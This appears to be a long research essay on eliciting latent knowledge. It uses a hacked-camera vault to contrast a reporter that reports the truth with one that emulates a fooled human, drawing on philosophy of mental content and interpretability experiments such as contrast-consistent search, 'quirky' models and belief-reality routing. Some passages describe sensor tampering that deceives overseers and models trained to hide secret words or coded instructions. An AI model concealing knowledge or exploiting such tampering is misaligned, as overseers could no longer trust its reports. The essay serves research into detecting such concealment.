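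A psychological theory of people's errors could help to separate those errors from their causal model. Rehder tests a theory on which people have a correct causal network in mind but reason with it carelessly. According to the theory, they imagine possible states of the system one at a time, each only slightly different from the last, starting from one that obviously fits the links, such as everything present or everything absent. Their answers would be right if they imagined thousands of states, but they seem to imagine only a dozen or so, which biases their answers towards the starting states.

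The theory predicts when the errors will disappear. In Rehder's experiment, one variable causes two others, and each of those causes a fourth. When every cause made its effect more likely, participants violated the Markov condition as usual. When the experimenters described one of the last two links as preventing its effect, no combination of values obviously fitted all the links, and the violations disappeared. A tester could use such a theory to remove the effects of careless reasoning from a person's answers and keep the underlying causal network. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, the theory would supply the missing assumption about the planner. The evidence for it covers only networks of three or four variables that participants had just learned, and it doesn't identify false beliefs within the network.

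People also differ from person A in a way that helps the translating map. Dettki and colleagues fit the students' answers with a formula in which each cause may fail to produce the effect and the effect may occur without either cause. The fitted values suggest that people make some allowance for causes nobody has mentioned. The vault is a special case of this formula, in which a present diamond always appears on the screen and an absent one appears with probability b. A typical person may thus allow for unexplained faults without being told about hacking, although nothing in the data suggests that they would estimate the rate correctly.

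Most of the more than 20 language models that Dettki and colleagues tested differed from people. They explained away more strongly, mostly satisfied the Markov condition, and relied more heavily on the stated links. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave almost no weight to unmentioned causes. The comparison is indirect because the models gave their own judgements rather than predicting a person's. Still, a tester who substituted a language model's causal judgements for a person's might get something close to person A's belief in a perfect camera, and with it a bias towards emulation.

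### Assuming a person with a clean model

Someone working on the worst case could reply that the psychology doesn't matter. Even if humans don't reason with a tidy causal network, beings who do are possible, and a good method for eliciting an AI's knowledge should work for them too. Messier reasoning doesn't obviously make elicitation easier. So it makes sense to start with a person whose mechanisms are explicit, and to consider people with messier reasoning later.

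This is a good reason to use clean models when looking for counterexamples, since one failure is enough to reject a proposal under a worst-case standard. But a test that succeeds for a person with a clean model may still fail for people whose models change with the question.

A clean model can also be false. Person A's original model has two variables and one exact rule, and it is enough to make the criterion select the relocated map. Premise 3 requires a person whose model is both clean and accurate, and worst-case reasoning does not justify assuming this. The worst case would more naturally include person A, along with a hack that reaches the scale.

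## Counterfactual accounts of error in the philosophy of mind

Philosophers of mind have long argued over questions like whether person A's word "diamond" means the stone or whatever the camera sends. One of their best-known answers is a counterfactual test. They wanted to explain how a physical state can be about something, so they tried not to assume that anyone already knows what the thinker means.

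### The disjunction problem

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, causal theories begin with the idea that thoughts of dogs are about dogs because dogs cause them. Fred Dretske's influential version, in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), starts from the sense in which smoke carries information about fire. Boghossian's *Naturalizing Content* reduces such theories to the basic formula that a mental symbol expresses a property P if it is a law that Ps cause the symbol to occur.

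The formula that a symbol means whatever regularly causes it can't account for mistakes. Suppose horses regularly cause a certain symbol in somebody's mind, and cows seen on dark nights do too. When a cow causes the symbol, we want to say the person has mistaken a cow for a horse. But under the formula, the symbol means "horse or cow on a dark night", so the thought is correct. Jerry Fodor made this difficulty famous in 1984, and it became known as the disjunction problem.

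*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) notes that information in Dretske's sense is factive, so smoke can carry the information that there is a fire only if there is one. A thought can be false, so its content can't simply be the information it carries. A thought can also have causes that are neither errors nor part of its content. The question "What kind of animal is named 'Fido'?" can make somebody think of a dog without any false belief, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content* points out, but "dog" does not mean that question.

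In the small vault, the unwanted disjunction "the diamond is present or the camera is hacked" is max(D', H'), which is the variable for the camera signal, S'. A map that reads the diamond from the signal therefore gives the person's word "diamond" this disjunctive meaning, under which the person at the screen is never wrong.

Dretske used learning to explain error. A teacher trains a pupil to produce a symbol in response to dogs, in good light and with nothing in the way. If a fox causes the pupil to produce the symbol after training ends, the pupil has made an error. Fodor objected that a fox appearing just before the end of training would also have caused the pupil to produce the symbol. The pupil might equally well have learned "dog or fox", and only the teacher's intention favours "dog". But intentions already have meaning, which is what the theory was supposed to explain. Training a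 reporter while guards protect the camera likewise doesn't settle which concept the reporter has learned.

Others appeal to evolution. If a rabbit freezes when certain neurons fire, and this saved its ancestors from dogs, perhaps the neurons represent dogs. But the neurons also fire at things that only look like dogs, and freezing at anything that looked like a dog would have saved the ancestors just as well, so the neurons may instead represent anything that looks like a dog.

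### Dispositions to make mistakes

Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) develops an argument that even a fuller record of how somebody uses a word would not settle what it means. Suppose you have never added numbers as large as 57, and somebody asks you for 68 + 57. You answer 125. A sceptic says that by "plus" you have always meant "quus", a function that gives the sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. Your past answers fit both functions, so the sceptic asks what makes 125 right and 5 wrong.

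You could reply that you were always disposed to say 125, even though nobody had asked, but people are also disposed to make mistakes. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022), Smith always forgets to carry and so answers 28 to 19 + 19. We want to say that Smith means addition and gets it wrong, but if Smith's dispositions fix the meaning, Smith means a different function, for which 28 is correct. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* explains that a defender of the dispositional view can't say Smith intends to add but slips, because that assumes the meaning the dispositions were supposed to supply.

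Even a complete record of what person A would say at the screen doesn't show which answers are mistakes. Kripke made this point about meaning, and it matches what Armstrong and Mindermann showed for preferences.

Jared Warren proposed in 2020 that what a speaker means depends only on how they would answer in normal situations, when they are sober, rested and otherwise clearheaded. Someone means addition if they reliably give the sum in those situations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that a clearheaded person might also mean some other function and miscalculate it, and that it is hard to exclude this without stipulating that the person means addition. When someone judges events from a camera feed, being clearheaded doesn't prevent errors, since a sober person will believe a good fake. We would also have to require that the feed be accurate, and then specify every way it could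 be inaccurate.

Kripke suggests, on Wittgenstein's behalf, that we call a speaker wrong when their answer disagrees with the community's. In *The Rule-Following Considerations*, Boghossian objects that a community that knew it had become bad at arithmetic would require a speaker to give the actual sum rather than agree with the community's answers. The vault example illustrates the objection, because during a theft concealed by hacking, everyone watching the screen agrees that the diamond is there.

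### Asymmetric dependence

Fodor's solution, published in *Psychosemantics* (1987) and later refined, is that errors depend on correct uses, but not the reverse. A cow on a dark night makes us think "horse" only because horses do. If horses stopped having this effect, so would the cow. But if we learned to recognise cows in the dark, horses would still make us think "horse".

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's formulation, a symbol "X" means X if three conditions hold:

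1. It is a law that Xs cause "X"s.
2. If things of some other kind, Y, also cause "X"s, their doing so depends on Xs causing "X"s, and the reverse is not true.
3. This dependence is simultaneous: breaking the first link at some moment breaks the second at that same moment.

The third condition deals with cases like Pavlov's dog. A bell makes the dog salivate only because food did so first, but salivation doesn't mean "food". Once the dog has learned the association, the bell's effect no longer depends on the food's effect in the required way. Fodor offers the conditions as sufficient for meaning, so a symbol might get its meaning in some other way. His laws also hold only when other things are equal, like the laws of geology.

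Boghossian quotes a version in terms of possible worlds. There must be a world in which only cows cause "cow"s, and it must be nearer to ours than any world in which only non-cows do. Whether this condition is met depends on which changes to our world count as small.

Fodor's counterfactual test for separating content from error changes the mechanisms that connect diamonds and pictures to the person's judgements. Under the interventional criterion, a tester instead sets D' to 0, which removes the diamond but lets the usual mechanisms determine what the person sees. The table applies Fodor's test to a judgement of "diamond" that a fake picture causes.

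| Change | Does a real diamond still cause the judgement? | Does a fake picture? |
|---|---|---|
| The person starts using "diamond" for pearls | No | No |
| The person learns to recognise fake pictures | Yes | No |
| Somebody leaves a cap on the camera lens | No | Yes |

The first two rows show the pattern Fodor's account requires, so it counts the response to the fake as an error. The third row shows the opposite pattern, assuming that the hack feeds in its picture behind the lens. Fodor could reply that the law that diamonds cause "diamond" judgements holds only other things being equal, so a lens cap interferes with the law without breaking it. A tester would then have to know which changes break a law and which only interfere with it.

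Fodor's test needs much less knowledge of the person than commuting does in one respect, because it uses no failure rates. Commuting could depend on how accurately A estimated the rate of camera faults. Fodor's test can give the right answer for A as well as B, provided that A would withdraw the judgement "diamond" on learning to recognise a hack. If A said that the hack made no difference, "diamond" would probably mean the camera signal. As with commuting, the tester still needs to know which belief A would give up. A's record can't show this if A has never found out about a hack, but the tester could ask.

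### Images on the retina

Causal theorists have to explain why a thought of a dog is about the dog and not about something in between, such as the image on the retina. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an artificial case where dogs cause "dog" thoughts only through a single type of retinal image. If the image stopped causing the thoughts, dogs would stop causing them too. But if dogs came to look different, the old image would still cause the thoughts. By Fodor's conditions, the thoughts are therefore about the image.

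The camera signal has this position in the small vault. Diamonds no longer affect the person's judgement if we disconnect the signal from the screen, but the signal still affects it if we disconnect the diamond from the signal. The test therefore selects S', as commuting did for the map that reads the diamond from the signal.

Fodor replied that people can recognise a cow in endlessly many ways. With suitable background beliefs, the faintest glimpse or smell might be enough, so almost any pattern of stimulation could connect cows with cow thoughts. No finite list covers all these patterns, and Fodor denied that a simple symbol can mean an open-ended disjunction. Similarly, a person might learn from a scale, a guard or next week's newspaper that the diamond has gone. The reply helps only if the person has such other routes, much as a second effect of the diamond helped with commuting, and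 not if their every thought about the diamond depends on one camera.

Having many routes from dogs to "dog" thoughts creates another difficulty. If dogs changed their look, sound and smell, they would no longer cause "dog" thoughts, but each of the old sights and sounds still would. If one of those sights stopped causing the thoughts, dogs would still cause them through their sound. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there may then be no single link on which all the others depend, in which case Fodor's conditions would assign no meaning.

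One alternative restricts in advance what a symbol can mean. Under Robert Rupert's Best Test Theory (1999), which covers only terms for natural kinds, such as species and chemical substances, a term refers to the kind whose members cause it most efficiently. In the small vault, diamonds, hacks and signals showing a diamond all produce the judgement every time, so efficiency alone doesn't determine which of them it is about. The restriction to natural kinds does, since diamond is a natural kind and a camera signal presumably isn't. But the restriction would not help with a question such as whether the vault door is locked.

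### Which possibility is nearest

Fodor's conditions also require us to decide what would happen if a familiar link broke, and the answer isn't always clear. In *A Theory of Reference*, Hilary Putnam imagines that pictures of cats no longer made people think or talk of cats. The nearest such world might be one in which most people don't know what cats look like, so seeing a cat wouldn't make them think or talk of cats either. Each link would then depend on the other. Putnam suggests that Fodor could answer by requiring only that cats *sometimes* cause the word, since a few biologists would still recognise a cat.

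Putnam thinks impostors are harder for Fodor's account to handle. People who pretend to be soldiers cause others to say "soldier". Under Fodor's conditions, this is an error only if impostors could stop having this effect while real soldiers still had it. But as long as "soldier" means soldier, a good impostor will get people to say it. The nearest world in which no impostor succeeds may well be one in which the word means something else, so real soldiers would not cause people to say it either. Fodor could imagine a world in which people always recognise impostors, but Putnam says that world is extremely far from ours.

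A convincing fake diamond is an impostor of this kind. The better the fake, the more we would have to change people or their instruments to stop it from fooling them, and the more distant the possible world that Fodor's test relies on. The test is therefore least reliable when the tampering is most skilful.

Boghossian imagines an extreme case of this, a substance called ABC that differs from water only in ways that would show near the centre of a black hole. No human could survive there to measure the difference. People therefore could not stop ABC from causing "water" thoughts while water still caused them, so Fodor's original theory implies that "water" means "water or ABC". Boghossian thinks the word means only water, because it names the kind of stuff that most of our local samples belong to.

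Fodor responded by adding that some actual uses of a symbol must have come from the thing it means. This condition excludes ABC if ABC exists only on Pluto and has never caused anybody to think "water". Boghossian puts traces of ABC in our lakes, where it occasionally causes the thought. The condition then no longer excludes ABC, although ABC is still only an impurity. The Alignment Research Center's hardest cases, in which no later observation would reveal the tampering, are similar. Fodor's condition would exclude a perfect simulation that has never happened, but not one that has fooled people once in a thousand cases.

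### Meaning in the explanation of meaning

The most common complaint about asymmetric dependence is that it is circular. A thought is an event in the brain, and a microelectrode could presumably cause that event whether or not dogs did, so it is unclear why a fox should be able to cause it only because dogs can. The natural explanation is that the symbol means "dog" and we mistake foxes for dogs. But that explanation relies on the symbol's meaning, which Fodor wanted the dependence to explain.

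Fodor's exchange with Boghossian about water shows how difficult this is to avoid. Suppose XYZ is another liquid that looks like water. Our world could change so that people apply "water" only to water, or so that they apply it only to XYZ. Fodor argues that both changes require a way of telling the liquids apart, but that the second also requires changing people's intention to use "water" for whatever is the same kind of stuff as their local samples, so the second world is further from ours. He adds that we can count this extra change without describing it as a change of intention.

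Boghossian objects that the physical changes may differ in size. A slight alteration to our noses might make XYZ stink to us, while recognising water without fail might require elaborate new instruments. The XYZ world would then need two small changes and the water world one large one. We can guarantee that the water world is nearer only by giving special weight to the change of intention, and doing so assumes the notion Fodor was trying to explain. The lens cap is a similar case, because it is a very small physical change after which only fakes have any effect.

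Boghossian also doubts that anybody could recognise the situation Fodor needs, in which only the right things cause a symbol. Somebody who sees a currawong, a black and white Australian bird, may think it is a magpie because they believe there are no currawongs in Australia, or because the Pope told them it was a magpie. Almost any belief could lead to the mistake, so to certify that only magpies can cause the thought, we would have to rule out an unlimited list of background beliefs without relying on facts about meaning.

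Circularity matters less for a tester than for Fodor, who wanted to explain meaning in terms of causes alone. A tester may assume that people intend "diamond" to refer to a kind of stone, as long as this knowledge doesn't come from the map under test. But the tester then relies on prior knowledge of what people mean.

### Sensitivity and knowledge

Robert Nozick used similar conditionals in *Philosophical Explanations* (1981) to define knowledge. As *Sensitivity Principle in Epistemology* (2020) sets out the definition, a person knows that p if and only if:

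1. p is true;
2. the person believes that p;
3. if p were false, the person would not believe that p;
4. if p were true, the person would believe that p.

The third is the sensitivity condition. Becker and Black, in *The resilience of sensitivity*, trace earlier forms of it to Dretske in 1971 and Alvin Goldman in 1976.

Suppose the diamond is in the small vault and the camera is working properly. If the diamond were gone, the screen would show an empty pedestal and the person watching it would not believe the diamond was there, so their belief is sensitive. Now suppose somebody has hacked the camera but left the diamond in place. The person's belief is still true, but they would hold it even if the diamond were gone, so they don't know the diamond is there. Under asymmetric dependence, by contrast, "diamond" means the same thing in both cases, because hacking a camera doesn't change what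 the word means.

To test whether a belief is sensitive, we vary the facts and keep the belief's meaning fixed, so the test can't determine what the belief means. If "diamond" meant the camera signal, the person's belief would be sensitive on both days, because an empty signal always gives an empty screen. A tester who judged interpretations by how much knowledge they attribute to the person would choose the signal as the meaning of "diamond".

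Demski read Nozick's conditionals as conditional probabilities after the domino example, and in *ELK Thought Dump* combined the last two conditions into a requirement that what the reporter says about a fact correlate highly with that fact. The emulating map does well on this requirement in the small vault because hacked thefts are so rare there.

### Representation in language models

*Operationalizing representation in natural language processing* (Harding, 2023) applies these questions to neural networks. *Representation in large language models* (2025) describes Harding's three criteria for a pattern of activations to represent a property Z. The pattern must bear information about Z, the system must use that information to perform its task, and the pattern must be able to misrepresent Z. Harding makes these criteria testable using probing classifiers (small models trained to predict a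 property from a network's activations) and other interpretability techniques.

A predictor might store the camera signal in one group of activations and the diamond's presence in another. The signal almost always matches the diamond's presence, so a probe would find information about the diamond in both groups. The predictor might also use both groups to forecast the picture, except during a hack, when the signal alone is enough. Whether the network uses its information about the diamond therefore depends on the cases and the task. *Representation in large language models* criticises Harding's criteria for being tied to a task in this way, because this dependence makes claims about what a network represents less general.

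Harding includes misrepresentation as a third criterion because representing something correctly should explain why a system succeeds, and misrepresenting it should explain why the system fails. *Representation in large language models* rejects this criterion, arguing that neither correct representation nor misrepresentation explains anything by itself. But without an account of misrepresentation, we can't say whether the signal group is wrong about the diamond during a hacked theft or right about the signal. Harding's criterion requires only that error be possible, so a researcher must decide whether Z is the diamond or the signal before looking for an actual error.

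## What experiments on language models show

Researchers who look for knowledge inside language models usually want to find a pattern of activations that represents whether a statement is true. In observational studies, they train a probe to predict this from the activations and measure how often it is right. In interventional studies, they change the activations and see what the network does next.

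### Looking for truth without labels

Human labels contain human errors, so Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without them. Their method, contrast-consistent search, turns each question into two statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and records the network's activations for each. It subtracts the average "yes" activation from the "yes" versions and the average "no" activation from the "no" versions, so that a probe can't just detect the last word. It then looks for a direction in the activations that assigns the two statements probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ with the lowest average penalty:

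(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is 0 when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second stops the probe from giving every statement a probability of 0.5. The penalty doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true", so Burns and colleagues scored each probe both ways and kept the higher accuracy.

Across ten datasets and five models, the probes averaged 71.2 percent accuracy, compared with 67.2 percent for the models' own answers, after a correction for favouring one answer, and 83.7 percent for probes trained on labels. Burns and colleagues also put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. This had little effect on most models, but one model's accuracy fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while the probe's accuracy on that model rose from 82.1 to 83.8 percent. This observational evidence suggests that a network can represent the right answer internally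 while giving a wrong one.

But the penalty is lower for consistent answers, and a mistaken person can be perfectly consistent. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can give a penalty of zero. If p⁺ equals the feature and p⁻ equals one minus the feature, both terms are zero. In the small vault, D', S' and V' would each give a penalty of zero as answers to whether the diamond is there.

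The theorem doesn't determine which feature a search will find, so Farquhar and colleagues tested the question on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, using film reviews. To each prompt they added a sentence giving the randomly chosen opinion of a character called Alice, described as an expert. Contrast-consistent search and two other unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately but failed to predict whether the review was positive.

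In a subtler version, the prompt showed how Alice had classified other texts but did not state her opinion of the text in question. She had classified them all correctly except those about companies, which she always got wrong because she disliked capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the contrast-consistent probes gave Alice's wrong answer. These probes differed from the rest only in their random starting values. The other unsupervised methods mostly gave the right answer.

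These results are also observational, and Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes in the film experiment may only detect whether the word "positive" or "negative" occurs twice, and may not represent Alice's opinion at all. Like the vault, the experiments have a character whose view differs from the facts, but in the experiments the prompt contains that view, or a rule for working it out, and the researchers know the right answer.

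### Models trained to make mistakes

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built mistakes into language models by fine-tuning eight models on each of 12 datasets. The resulting 96 models answered correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and made a systematic error when it contained the name Bob. On addition problems, for instance, when the name was Bob, the models accepted a sum only if its first digit was one too high.

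Mallen and colleagues trained probes only on Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's. On Alice's prompts the correct answer and the model's output are the same, so a probe could learn either. They note this ambiguity, and the second theorem of Friedl and colleagues depends on it. In these experiments the probes usually learned the correct answer, and the best recovered 89 percent of the gap between untruthful and truthful performance.

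A harder test used the easiest quarter of Alice's questions for training and the hardest quarter of Bob's for testing. The score was the chance that a probe rates a random true item above a random false one, so guessing gives 0.5. The best method scored 0.79, compared with a floor of 0.53 from probes trained to give Bob's answers and a ceiling of 0.87 from probes trained on the truth in Alice's prompts. It therefore recovered about 75 percent of the gap. Probes on middle layers tended to follow the truth, while probes on later layers sometimes followed the answer the model was about to output.

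Mallen and colleagues' main results are observational, but an appendix adds interventions. They reflected the activations across the plane perpendicular to a probe's direction, which should turn "true" into "false", and checked whether the output changed. It changed far more when they found the direction by subtracting the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones than when they used logistic regression. But the effects were fairly small in the middle layers, where the probes generalised best.

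This is probably the closest experiment to the vault so far, and its results are encouraging about what training tends to favour. But keeping track of the truth is useful to a quirky model, because it has to answer correctly whenever Alice's name appears. Mallen and colleagues note that a model might instead always use a mechanism that doesn't track truth and goes wrong only on questions nobody can check. Their experiments don't cover that case, which is the one in the vault.

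Sometimes two different hidden variables explain everything visible equally well, as the diamond and the camera signal do for person A. Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Latent Causal Probing*, give the example of a robot on a grid whose program tells it to put down a marker and then turn right. Under a rival reading, the first command means "jump to a random place" and the second means "go back, put down a marker and turn right". The robot ends up in the same state under both readings, but its position after the first command differs.

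Jin and Rinard studied a language model trained on programs that transform grids, with only the starting and final grids shown in training. To test whether the model represented the intermediate grids, they trained one probe to predict the real ones and a second to predict those that would result from a rival reading of the programs. If the first probe is more accurate, and the rival grids are no harder for a probe to work out, the advantage must come from the model. They found such an advantage, including on unfamiliar sequences of actions.

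A tester could compare probes for D' and S' in the same way. This test would also be observational, since it leaves the model's activations unchanged. It would require an exact causal model of the data and, for the vault, correct labels for hacked thefts.

### Changing the direction instead of reading it

A probe can be accurate without having found anything the network uses. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, tested for this in LLaMA-2 models, using simple statements such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan". They trained several kinds of probe. They then added each probe's direction to the activations for a false statement about the meaning of a Spanish word and checked whether the model labelled it TRUE. They scored the effect as 0 if nothing changed and 1 if the model became as confident as it was about true statements.

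The table gives their scores for turning false into true in the model with 13 billion parameters.

| Statements used to train the probe | Logistic regression | Difference in averages |
|---|---|---|
| Cities and their countries | 0.13 | 0.77 |
| The same, with negated versions added | 0.33 | 0.85 |
| Non-factual text with likely or unlikely endings | 0.05 | 0.70 |

The different kinds of probe had very similar accuracy on the Spanish statements, so accuracy alone would not have revealed these differences. The gap between methods was much smaller in the 70-billion-parameter model.

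The last row shows that interventions can mislead too. Those probes learned to tell likely text from unlikely text and did poorly at recognising truth in general, yet one of their directions was nearly as effective in the intervention as a direction trained on true statements. This may be because truth and likelihood had a correlation of 0.95 on the Spanish statements. Marks and Tegmark also say that they cannot separate "true" from "commonly believed", the distinction that matters in the vault, because all of their statements are uncontroversial.

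The way truth directions arise may make translation of human concepts hard to tell from emulation of human error. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer network on data in which true statements tend to appear with other true statements, and false with false. The network first memorised individual facts, then learned to separate true from false because the distinction helped it predict the rest of the text. If truth directions arise this way, a mistake that nearly all careful writers share would presumably end up on the "true" side, since it appears in the same texts as true statements.

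An intervention can also have a large effect on the output but reveal very little. Pîslar and colleagues point out that a high-level model with no internal structure is trivially faithful. In their addition task, a high-level model whose only inner variable was the finished total passed the interchange test perfectly at every layer. Similarly, changing a variable that held "about to answer TRUE" would control the answer completely without showing how the network reached it.

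*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes agents moving around a grid. The researchers could decode task-relevant information from an agent's activations even when it acted badly. Editing the text of the agent's reasoning strongly redirected its choice of action, whereas editing a hidden representation that predicted how decisive the agent would be had much less effect. A reporter that read such a representation might answer questions about the grid accurately, but a test that changed the representation and watched the agent's behaviour could miss this.

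### What is true and what somebody believes

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) tests this distinction by intervening on a language model. The model reads short stories in which two characters each change the state of an object and may or may not see what the other does. According to the paper's causal analysis, the model labels characters, objects and states by their order in the story, then uses these labels to look up the right state when asked what a character believes. If the story says that one character can see the other, the model creates another label, which it uses to look up what the observed character did and update the observer's beliefs.

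Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot in language models*, study how a model keeps such a belief apart from the facts. In a typical prompt, Anna believes the cup is blue, but it is really red. The researchers then ask the model for the colour, either according to Anna or in fact. They tested three families of open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, looking for small sets of directions in the activations that they could copy from one prompt to another to change the answer.

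One set of directions holds the colour itself. A set trained to change the answer about Anna's belief also changed the answer about reality, at 87 to 95 percent of its full effect. So these directions control which colour the model reports, but not whether that colour is the believed one or the true one. Different directions, called "routers", control that at the point where the model answers the question. Copying the routers from a prompt about a different object in a different colour switched the answer between the believed colour and the true one in every case, and never carried over the other object's colour. The routers for belief and for reality are largely separate, since using the wrong one gave at most 28 percent of the effect.

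An observational test would have suggested a different conclusion. In one model, a probe on the activations for the colour word perfectly classified whether the word came from the sentence about belief or the sentence about reality, but the directions that control the colour at that word don't select between belief and reality.

To check that the network normally uses the routers, Steele and colleagues removed them during ordinary runs. In OLMo-2, one of the models, correct answers about belief fell from 95.6 percent to 0, and correct answers about reality from 100 to 2.2 percent. Removing a random set of directions of the same size did almost nothing.

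This is good evidence that a language model can hold both a fact and somebody's mistaken belief about it, and switch between them. A reporter could then either translate or emulate, at least for simple facts. The evidence doesn't show which one a reporter would learn from the answers of people who were fooled.

The prompts are also much easier than the vault. They state both colours, and "reality" is whatever the narrator says is real. In a second kind of prompt, which comes closer to the vault, Anna sees Ben paint the cup blue but doesn't see somebody repaint it red. The model has to work out her belief from what she could see, as an emulating map would for the person at the screen. In a related test with two painters and one observer, changing which painter the observer saw changed the model's answer about the observer's belief in about 99 percent of cases. But that intervention changed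 the text of the prompt, which still stated what had happened to the cup. A predictor that had inferred a theft from an incomprehensible sequence of actions would have no such statement in its input.

### Explainers that answer from the text

Activation oracles, which answer questions about another model's activations, seem the most natural candidates for a reporter. Karvonen and colleagues trained theirs on about a million examples, which included questions about a model's instructions, yes-or-no classification and predicting nearby words. When tested on 20 models trained never to say a secret word, an oracle named the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier method that used the models' internals. On a model that followed coded instructions without revealing them, the figures were 59 and 52 percent.

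This is observational evidence about reading a state, and the researchers could mark the answers only because they had planted the secrets.

When the answer can be worked out from the text, an oracle can take a shortcut that *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) calls text inversion. The oracle reconstructs the surrounding text from the activations, then answers from that text as any outside reader could. An emulating map similarly answers from the predicted footage, and a score on ordinary questions would not reveal either shortcut.

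To discourage text inversion, Bauer and colleagues had another language model split a piece of the target model's reasoning in two and write a question about the second part that would be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from the activations. Switching to these questions raised the oracle's score on their benchmark from 0.244 to 0.310, where 0 is chance, and further changes raised it to 0.435. The correct answers come from the second part of the reasoning. The hardest vault cases have no such source of correct answers, because no later observation reveals the theft.

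Even the improved oracles often invent details. One remedy is to ask the same question ten times and keep an answer only if at least eight attempts agree on it. On the secret-word task, this raised accuracy from 46.6 to 94.3 percent but left answers for only 19.4 percent of the items. Requiring agreement filters out guesses, but it wouldn't filter out emulation, because a reporter that emulated the person at the screen could answer "present" all ten times.

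### States a network never reaches by itself

Grant and colleagues, who described the hidden pathways that interventions can activate, also show that unnatural states are hard to avoid. Suppose a network's natural states fill a disc of radius 1, and a researcher combines the first coordinate of the state (1, 0) with the second coordinate of the state (0, 1). The result, (1, 1), is outside the disc, about 1.41 from its centre. They prove that enough such swaps will produce a state outside the natural region unless that region is a box lined up with the axes.

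An intervention may have effects outside the contexts the tester checks. In a small constructed network, Grant and colleagues made a change that had the expected result in one context but produced an unrelated answer in another. Without the change, the network would not have given that answer in either context. Ruling out such effects would require testing every context.

This is a problem in the vault case because the most informative intervention sets two variables to a combination that rarely occurs naturally. A predictor that has rarely or never represented a hacked theft may have no normal response to D' = 0 and H' = 1. If a map then gives the wrong answer, the map may be wrong, or the intervention may have put the predictor into a state that doesn't represent a theft.

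As a partial remedy, Grant and colleagues propose penalising changed states for differing from the average of natural states with the same variable values. In an artificial task, training on this penalty alone cut one measure of the difference from 0.032 to 0.007, and the interventions still worked more than 99 percent of the time. It also helped the learned directions carry over to new cases. They stress that the penalty reduces the risk of hidden pathways but does not remove it. In the vault, a tester would need correctly labelled natural examples of hacked thefts to compute the average.

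Sutter and colleagues' experiments on untrained networks raise a related worry, that Steele and colleagues' search may have created the directions it found. Steele and colleagues kept the map linear and tested removal on ordinary runs, both of which make this less likely. But one of their other controls failed on the Qwen models, which they attribute to slightly unnatural states.

### The missing comparison

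None of these experiments compares a translating map with an emulating map under interventions on hidden variables. A limited literature search found no study that does, although one may exist.

Such a comparison looks feasible on a small scale. Researchers could simulate many vaults and train a network to predict what the screen shows from a description of what happens in each vault, much as Jin and Rinard's model learned from simulated robots. They would train one probe on the diamond's true location and another on the answers of someone watching the screen. They could then swap the internal states for the diamond and the hack between runs, as Steele and colleagues did with colours, and check whether only the first probe follows the diamond when the camera is hacked. A third probe, trained only on vaults whose cameras haven't been hacked, would show whether ordinary training tends to produce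 the first kind of probe or the second.

The researchers would know which internal states to swap because they wrote the simulator and could label every hack. Researchers had the same advantage in most existing experiments, where they chose Bob's errors, planted the secret word or wrote both colours into the prompt. To study the harder case, they could give the testing to a second team that sees only the screen and has to find the hack.
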